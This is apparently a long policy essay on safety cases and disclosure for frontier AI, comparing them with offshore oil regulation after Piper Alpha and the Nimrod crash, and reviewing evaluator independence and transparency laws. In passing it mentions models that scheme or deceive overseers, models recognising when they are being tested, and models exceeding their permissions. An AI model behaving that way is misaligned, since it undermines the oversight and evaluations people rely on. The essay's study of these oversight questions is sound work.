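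Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers start with a list of hazards and record what they did about each one at every stage. If one hazard is that the model could help someone make biological weapons, a developer might train it to refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards because that training is imperfect, and then name the person who accepts the remaining risk. An outsider could learn from such a record what the developer changed to make the model safer, as well as how the model scored. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided.

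Some of their complaints are about technique. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's safety case. The omission matters because the argument is where the developer would have to explain why a model that fails a test could not succeed in the real world.

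AI researchers have some reasonable answers to this criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several of the papers they criticise, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, do briefly mention earlier stages of development. A general-purpose model also has no single use for which its developer could list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from safety engineering, accept that this makes the traditional approach difficult, and suggest working through representative applications. The lack of a single use is a weaker defence for DeepMind than for most developers, because its safety case covered use inside the company, where it could have found out what the model was doing.

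Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also objects to safety cases, but for a different reason. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that companies should concentrate on gathering evidence and publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since both dislike documents that start from the conclusion that a system is safe. Risk reports have a practical advantage, because a company that cannot honestly claim its model is safe enough can still report how large it thinks the risk is.

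The critics' remedy is also untested on frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues present a worked example covering two dangers, deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, but they assembled its evidence from existing research and did not apply it to a real model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call the work on frontier safety cases essential but object that it covers models in isolation from the settings where people use them. They also acknowledge the criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are effective for regulating any industry. DeepMind's departures from established practice are therefore good reasons to doubt its argument, but they do not show that a conventional safety case would have made Gemini safer.

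## The record of safety cases in oil, aviation and other industries

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from older industries, but the advice is worth following only if safety cases made those industries safer. Offshore oil and gas is probably the best place to check, because Britain has required a safety case for every installation in its waters since the 1990s, and the regulator and outside researchers have tried to measure the results.

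### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, when workers restarted it after maintenance. The explosions and fire that followed killed 167 of the 229 people on board.

The government then regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed rules, which had developed from 1930s onshore licences. As Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, a company that followed the rules had little reason to study the dangers of its own platform.

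Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to identify those dangers themselves and explain how they controlled them. He also recommended moving responsibility from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The government did both. Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each platform or rig had to show in a safety case that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. Existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted by the regulator. After that, it was an offence to operate without an accepted safety case or to fail to comply with one.

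The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how its inspectors handled the first safety cases. They usually discussed a concern informally, then sent the operator a formal note if they still needed an answer. By the end of March 1995 they had sent 588 notes about issues that would or might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes in management. Another 45% led operators to clarify their arguments, and the remaining 45% only produced extra information.

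Most of this correspondence therefore improved the document without changing the installation. But one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. The estimated costs of such changes ranged from about £10,000 to £8 million. The regulator also thought that companies had fixed problems before submitting anything because they expected its scrutiny. That effect could be as large as the direct one, but it can't be measured from the notes.

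A regulator's power to refuse safety cases can evidently have effects even if it refuses none. Baily, who worked for the British offshore regulator, reports in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) that by the deadline it had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none. Baily adds that it accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after inspectors questioned whether the risks to people were tolerable, and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

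Accepting a safety case based on an operator's promises also meant checking that the operator kept them. Inspectors drew up a rolling three-year plan for each installation, based partly on the weaknesses they had found in its safety case. Baily warns that offshore practices could easily drift from the safety case, especially as consultants on land had often helped write it and then moved on. Inspectors had already used their legal powers to make one operator share information about controlling hazards, as it had said it would in its safety case.

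The regulator had less influence over new designs. Operators had to submit a safety case for each new installation at the design stage, but some of the first 13 arrived too late for the inspectors' comments to have much effect. Operators can't write a detailed case until the design is nearly finished, and by then changes are expensive.

### Whether the installations became safer

The most impressive figure from this period is a 70% fall in risk. In the interim evaluation, this is a forecast for when operators had finished their planned improvements, but Baily presents it as already achieved.

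The forecast covered 13 installations. For each one, the operator had estimated a worker's yearly chance of being killed before and after the improvements. The regulator multiplied these estimates by the number of workers and added up the results. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction. For the other ten installations, the operators' figures imply that expected deaths fell by roughly half.

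These estimates came from the operators and their contractors, who had an interest in showing that the remaining risk would be low. The regulator argued that many errors would cancel out when the estimates before and after were compared. That is reasonable if a faulty method affected both estimates equally, but not if operators were too optimistic about how well the improvements would work. The owners of the three old platforms were also modifying them partly for commercial reasons, and the regulator accepted that its rules were unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement.

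Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed the workforce for the same evaluation and received 1,102 replies. Of those who replied, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. Yet nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, and more than a fifth thought the regulator wrote it. So some of this confidence came from people who misunderstood what a safety case was. The survey result is evidence of trust, perhaps more in the regulator than in the document.

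Acheampong and colleagues studied a more concrete measure, the number of accidental oil and gas releases. These releases can cause fires and explosions, as one did on Piper Alpha. British installations reported 4,294 of them between 1992 and 2012. After allowing for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth, Acheampong and colleagues found that releases fell by about 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, which amounts to a drop of about 40% over the period.

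This is better evidence than the forecast because it concerns events that happened, but it can't show that the safety case rules caused the fall. The study begins in 1995, two years after the rules took effect, so we can't tell from it whether releases were already falling before the rules. If releases had been falling by 3% a year throughout the 1980s because companies were fitting better valves, and that trend had continued, Acheampong and colleagues would have found almost the same decline without safety cases.

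The study has no comparison group, because the rules covered every installation in British waters. Similar installations outside the rules would have helped separate the effect of the rules from that of better valves, which would have reduced releases in both groups. Installations still waiting for their cases to be accepted would have made a poor comparison group, because all the operators were preparing their cases at the same time. The regulator had accepted only 89 cases by the end of March 1995 and accepted the rest over the next eight months.

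The study's results also depend on whether the model includes the price of oil, which weakens the link with the rules. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their main model, the estimated decline shrank to less than 1% a year and was no longer statistically significant. A second model, better suited to the uneven data, gave a decline of 3.6% a year. Adding the oil price made that estimate larger but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Prices mostly rose over these years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the passage of time.

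The timing also makes it less clear that safety cases reduced releases. From 1996 to 2005, the estimated rate of releases stayed within about 10% of its 1995 level. It then dropped, and from 2008 to 2010 it was about 40% lower. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which Acheampong and colleagues do not explain.) If safety cases worked quickly, most of the benefit should have come before 2005, and some of it before the study begins. Perhaps they worked slowly, or the revised regulations of 2005 helped, or the later fall had some other cause.

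### The Nimrod safety case

Britain's armed forces also use safety cases, and the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, failed badly. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturers had created this danger through three design changes, the first in about 1969.

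BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

That inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed the key dangers and had become essentially a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later classified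 that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

A clearer safety case might not have been enough to prevent this. BAE Systems' own records marked the fatal hazard as open, so a careful reader would have known that somebody still had to deal with it, but the people whose job was to read the reports carefully did not do so.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He was judging in hindsight, about a document that was never written, but his conclusion is plausible because the danger was physical and an engineer could have found it by looking at the pipes. He therefore recommended that the armed forces keep using safety cases, write them in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". Anthropic had a similar reason for calling its documents risk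 reports.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described wider problems with military safety cases. Consultants produced enormous documents, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft had a safety case. He wanted future documents to be short and easy to understand, but mainly for the benefit of people inside the organisation.

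The railways had a similar problem. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, and Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from it in which a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an audit can confirm that a company has followed its safety case even if the safety case is wrong.

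### Leveson's criticism and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage such failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She worries about confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. In her view, they would do better to look for ways the system could cause harm.

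Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without any confirmation bias. The Nimrod safety case, for example, began with a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". In a review of her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Peter Wilkinson objected that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. Wilkinson knew the subject well but was hardly neutral, since he had spent ten years at the British offshore regulator and helped to develop the safety case rules.

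He seems to be right about the missing source. But the North Sea figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they have the same weakness as Acheampong and colleagues' data. They are a reason to doubt that safety cases made offshore work more dangerous, but they don't show that safety cases made it safer. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies exist. The best he could point to was a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, but the benefits it covered were "perceived" ones.

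Wilkinson responds to the concern about confirmation bias by arguing that a competent regulator must challenge the safety case, which he thinks Leveson neglected. The process then doesn't depend on the biased engineer alone. He also points out that detailed rules rest on an unstated safety claim, roughly "follow these rules and you will be safe". The rules can be wrong, and nobody has to defend them for a particular platform.

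Leveson and Wilkinson may not disagree much. Leveson's criticism applies mainly to the people who write a safety case, and Wilkinson's defence depends on a competent regulator reviewing it. The Nimrod safety case was written by biased people and reviewed carelessly, so it supports her concern and isn't evidence against his remedy. But his remedy is hard to carry out, because the regulator needs staff who understand the system well enough to find what its designers missed.

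Leveson preferred to compare safety cases with the American navy's programme for its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson considers this a poor comparison for offshore oil. One organisation runs a few classes of submarine and can write detailed rules for them, whereas many companies operate offshore installations, nearly all of which are different. He adds that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. Frontier AI is similarly varied and fast-changing, which is an argument for asking AI developers to explain their own systems.

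### The lack of research on whether safety cases work

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety engineers who work on safety cases, consider the evidence for them weak. In *Safety Cases*, they found a large literature on how to structure, review and automate the documents, but very little on whether safety cases improve safety. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier publications and interviews. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), who reviewed practice across British industries, had already pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation.

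Habli and colleagues explain why better studies are hard to do. Serious accidents are rare, and companies seldom share their safety cases. A company will not pay to assess the same system twice by different methods, and two systems differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Safety cases also take money and attention from other work, so a fair test would compare them with the best alternative use of the same effort, such as writing and enforcing detailed standards.

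A proposed study would test safety cases for aircraft software. Some teams would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed list of hazards, and others would produce the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would first measure whether the engineers understood and controlled the hazards better, then count safety events caused by the software over five years. Measuring both would help show whether safety cases work and how.

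Habli and colleagues suggest testing two hypotheses. The first is that a clearer safety argument makes very little difference to the software that controls a conventional aircraft's brakes, because engineers already understand the problem. The second is that it does more good for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport, which is a newer and less familiar task. If both are right, AI could benefit more from clear safety cases than most industries have. Nobody seems to have tested them, so this is still a guess.

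Later work has not filled the gap. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) judges that practice remains mixed and proposes a new method in which engineers look for challenges to each claim as they write it. He illustrates the method with an imaginary insulin pump but does not test whether it reduces accidents.

### What carries over to AI

Even if the offshore rules did make platforms safer, the same approach might not work for AI. Offshore inspectors had legal power over a whole industry and could stop an installation from operating by rejecting its safety case. Frontier AI developers mostly don't need anyone to accept a safety case before they release a model, although governments have some other powers over them.

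Offshore operators also knew most of their main hazards, such as gas leaks, fires, storms and collisions with ships. They could put rough numbers on these hazards, which managers generally found useful, though some doubted the results. Nobody can put even a rough number on the chance that a model will deceive the people who oversee it. When DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, it hadn't defined severe harm.

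AI systems also change faster than offshore installations. One of the 13 installations in the 1995 forecast had started up in 1968, and operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. A leading AI company can release several models in a few months. The offshore regulator took two and a half years to assess its first 225 cases, and an AI regulator working at that speed would often be studying models that their developers had already replaced. Developers could write one case for a family of similar models and update it after important changes, but METR's doubts about how much Claude Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor show that similarity can be hard to judge.

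Offshore researchers also had accident statistics. Britain recorded an average of 215 oil and gas releases a year, enough to reveal a trend without waiting for another disaster like Piper Alpha. AI companies could count comparable events, such as cases in which a model exceeds its permissions or a safeguard turns out to be off. They would need to define these events the same way and search for them equally hard, or the company that searched hardest would look the most dangerous. If companies started counting before a regulator required safety cases, researchers would have the baseline that the offshore study lacks.

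Without these conditions, a good AI safety case is harder to write and check, and outside scrutiny may be more valuable. Habli and colleagues cite Ministry of Defence guidance that the argument should be more extensive, and the assessors more independent, when both the problem and the solution are new. By that standard, the most capable AI models need stricter review than oil platforms, but their review is currently less strict.

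### A readable document and a regulator who can refuse it

The offshore reforms required operators to explain their installations to an outsider and gave that outsider the power to stop them from operating. AI policy could separate these two measures. Offshore, both began at about the same time, along with other new regulations and heavy spending on equipment, so the accident figures can't show how much each contributed.

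The regulator's list of changes includes two drilling rigs where a device that separates gas from drilling mud did not meet British standards, and the owners replaced or modified it. An inspector checking against those standards could have found that fault without any safety argument. On a third rig, the owner could not show that it could pump water out of the lower hull if the pump rooms flooded, and it then agreed to install more valve controls and a backup battery. The requirement to explain the system seems to have exposed this weakness, and the owner had a strong reason to pay for the changes because it needed the regulator's acceptance.

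The earlier disasters show what can happen when one of the two is missing, or exists only on paper.

| Case | Did the operator have to explain its risks? | Could an outside body stop it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore industry before 1988 | Mostly had to follow rules | Yes, government inspectors had legal powers | Piper Alpha, 167 deaths |
| Nimrod, 2005 | Yes, in a safety case | Not effectively, since the ministry approved its own aircraft | XV230, 14 deaths |
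| British offshore industry after 1995 | Yes, in a safety case | Yes, the Health and Safety Executive | Fewer releases, cause uncertain |
| Frontier AI | Partly, and often by choice | Mostly not | Too few statistics to judge |

This comparison suggests that an explanation and the power to reject it work better together. The evidence is weak, since the first two cases are in the table only because they ended in disaster. Many other aircraft with poor safety cases presumably landed safely.

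METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, like the offshore inspectors' correspondence, mostly produced clarifications and extra information. About a tenth of the inspectors' notes also led to repairs, but METR reported no repairs resulting from its reviews of the written arguments. The inspectors' legal power is a likely reason for the difference. Another is that engineers usually know how to fix problems with steel and valves, while nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

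## Why companies disclose less than outsiders need

Britain's offshore operators had to explain their platforms to a regulator to be allowed to run them, but AI companies mostly choose how much to explain. A company that explains its system thoroughly bears nearly all of the burden, while many of the benefits go to others, including its rivals.

### What a company risks by publishing

Some of the information that outsiders want is valuable to competitors. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing. The worry about trade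 secrets has some basis, because a rival that knew exactly which sources xAI had used, and how it had filtered and mixed them, could skip many expensive experiments. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", which should reveal much less.

Documents also take time to prepare, so a model may be ready to sell before its documents are ready to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card despite its public commitments to publish such documents, and Stanford HAI reports that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. The late card caused Google some embarrassment, but it would presumably have lost customers if it had held the model back.

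A detailed document can help someone sue the company that wrote it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Orr writes that copyright suits have given developers a reason to be opaque about their data. A list of the books in a training set is also a list of possible claimants. Safety documents carry a similar risk. If a company describes a weakness that later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the description. This could push the company to fix the weakness, but it could also push it to stop recording weaknesses, which would leave its own engineers without the record too.

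A company that publishes a detailed argument gives its critics more to criticize. Outside reviewers could criticize the argument in Google DeepMind's safety case in detail only because the company had published it. When Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for contractors, that became a headline.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that companies that release early and revise often would explain their risk management poorly at first. It suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them. This approach would give a company some credit for admitting a doubt, which would be too lenient for a document that supports a release decision.

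### Why two laboratories may both withhold

Two competing laboratories can both withhold information even when both would be better off if they both published it. Suppose each must decide whether to publish a full safety argument. A laboratory that publishes loses 4 points through copying, delay, lawsuits and bad press, but its publication also gives each laboratory 3 points, because both can learn from the argument and both suffer when the industry has accidents. The numbers are invented, and the table shows the results.

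| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---:|---:|
| A publishes | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If company B publishes, company A gets 3 points by withholding and 2 by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses a point by publishing. So A does better by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both published.

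Withholding always gains a laboratory 1 point, so a rule that binds both laboratories can change the outcome if the average penalty for withholding is more than 1 point. With a fine of 5 points and a 10% chance of detection, the average penalty is only 0.5 points, and both will still withhold. If the chance of detection is 30%, the average penalty is 1.5 points, and both do better to publish. Neither is then fined, and each gets 2 points. A company could therefore sincerely ask the government to require disclosures that it won't make alone.

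The rule fails if companies can satisfy it with vague answers. Suppose a company can comply by writing a useless summary, and loses 0.5 points by doing so. It then gets 2.5 points overall if its rival publishes a full argument and loses 0.5 if its rival doesn't. With a full argument of its own, it would get 2 points in the first case and lose 1 in the second, so the summary is better either way. Both companies therefore publish vague summaries and end up slightly worse off than without a law. A rule that binds only A also fails, because B can withhold its argument and take the 3 points.

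One example of this sort of pressure concerns speed rather than disclosure. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recommended that laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Amodei's own explanation is that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

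Competition can also favour openness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. In the example above, publishing would become the better choice if it attracted staff or customers worth more than 1 point.

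This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in people believing it. It also depends on what recruits care about. They may admire a long risk report and never ask where the training data came from, which would fit Anthropic's record of saying a lot about risks and very little about training data.

### Company priorities or shared incentives

Stanford HAI's article on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index concludes that transparency depends primarily on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives like these. As evidence, it cites the spread of scores, from 14 to 95. If all the companies faced the same pressures and responded in the same way, their scores should have been much closer together.

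But disclosure can hurt some companies in an industry less than others. IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose if somebody copies its methods, and perhaps more to gain from reassuring customers. If laboratory A lost only 2 points by publishing, it would publish whatever B did. IBM's score of 95 could reflect its values, its commercial position or both, and the Index doesn't show which.

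The gaps that companies share are also hard to explain by individual priorities, since companies that disclosed mostly according to their own preferences would probably withhold different things. The Index describes the entire industry as systemically opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

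Differing priorities probably explain much of the difference in companies' rankings, but nearly all companies leave out the same topics because they share the same incentives. The authors seem to accept some of this, since they call the persistently opaque topics "ripe for policy intervention".

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

A company can avoid many of the drawbacks of publication by showing private material to a few reviewers. But developers have reasons to limit this too. The material could help attackers, internal records may contain customers' private data, and misunderstanding unfamiliar results could do damage. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much deeper outside audits, accepts that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential" and need experts to interpret them.

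There are also few qualified reviewers. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, and that assessors' methods could be inconsistent because the field lacked technical standards. Both points are fair, but the shortage results partly from limited access, since people cannot learn to audit frontier laboratories without getting into them.

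Security is a better reason to control how reviewers work than to keep them out. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues examine arrangements in which evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. They argue that this allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. They recommend starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

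Developers can also limit what their models do in ways that prevent researchers who have no agreement with the company from uncovering safety problems, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief based on a review of seven major companies' policies.

### Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewers

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Companies can still influence such evaluators' findings in several ways. In the Just Security article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

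The company usually chooses the reviewer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors good choices but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Even a company that chooses good reviewers can decline to invite its harshest critic back, and the reviewers know this.

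Money creates the same problem. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter stating that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Those conditions would help, but an evaluator funded by donations still needs access to do its work, and a company can withdraw that access as easily as it can end a contract.

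Whoever sets the scope of a review can make it ineffective by setting it too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An AI company could, for example, hire excellent reviewers to examine a model but leave its test machines out of the contract, even though the fault behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents was in the test machines.

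Wide access doesn't guarantee a useful result either, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*) that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make audits large and expensive.

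Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify companies' safety claims although companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around such claims. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

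Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may grow too fond of them. Chiodo imagines auditors going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The problem is hard to avoid because the conversations with staff that Chiodo wants also create the friendships. Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new team would have to learn the company from the beginning.

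The last source of influence is control over publication. Amodei says that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves any such right at the outset has already lost "in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. The open letter is less strict than Chiodo and would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, security, public safety and private information, but only through a process with a time limit.

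Amodei's list includes legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, but the letter's list does not. Privilege could matter a great deal after an accident, because a company whose lawyers run the investigation may be able to claim it over much of what they learn.

### What the law requires

Four laws now oblige developers to disclose something about their models or soon will. The table summarises them as of December 2026.

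| Law | What developers must write | Who sees it | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; risk reports for the most capable models | Mostly the EU's AI Office; the public sees the training-data summary | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
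| California SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office receives incident reports | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training data | The public | No body named in the law | None named in the law |
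| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Documents similar to those under SB 53, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European law goes furthest. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. If a model may pose "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model in this category and generally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless, for example, they cannot find qualified ones. Under the code, these evaluators should get adequate access, but much of what counts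 as adequate is unsettled.

The AI Office can read companies' safety reports closely, but the public sees much less. Companies publish summaries of these reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so an outside researcher may learn little from them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

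SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. For each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

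A company breaks SB 53 if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's mistaken belief that its contractor filters were on might well fall under this exception. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the European law. In the example of the two laboratories, a small fine with a low chance of detection changed nothing. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, which may help detect false statements better than waiting for the attorney general to notice them.

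New York's law will resemble California's, but it will set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office's ability to do more than collect documents will depend largely on the specialists it can hire.

### How companies have complied

The best evidence about compliance concerns training data, and it isn't encouraging. Orr describes early compliance with the data rules as "broad and vague" at best, and an earlier article in the same magazine, Tech Policy Press, accused big developers of skirting a training-data mandate. In its AB 2013 statement, OpenAI says it trains on public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. According to Orr, the statement does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is included, or say whether the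 data contains private information.

California's AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of twelve topics about training data, and it doesn't assign anyone to judge whether an answer is good enough. OpenAI may have complied with the wording while telling readers little they could not have guessed. The EU's template requires more detail, such as a list of the most heavily used web domains, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a complete summary can be hard to understand, as the AI Accountability Lab found with Amazon's.

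Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem, because they would show what a dataset contains but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages for training, and outsiders don't know how these programs decide which pages to collect first. Other research has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Explaining these choices would help safety reviewers more than a list of websites would, but it would also help rivals more, so companies would probably be more reluctant to do it.

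Anyone can check that a company has posted the framework SB 53 requires on its website, but checking that staff follow it requires internal records or an employee who is willing to speak.

The laws also leave companies much freedom in how they present the information. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) suggest adopting the standard topics, consistent methods and regular schedule of financial reporting. They point out that a single report cannot serve governments, investors and researchers, who need different information because they make different decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations, but the advice is still sensible. A common format would make vague answers easier to spot, because readers could compare them with a competitor's better ones.

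### The American government's testing framework

The US government has taken a more secretive approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

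Secret testing could still make models safer if government testers find faults and companies fix them. But outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for, how a model could fail, or what happens if it does. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) for strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to a government test whose standards and results nobody else can see.

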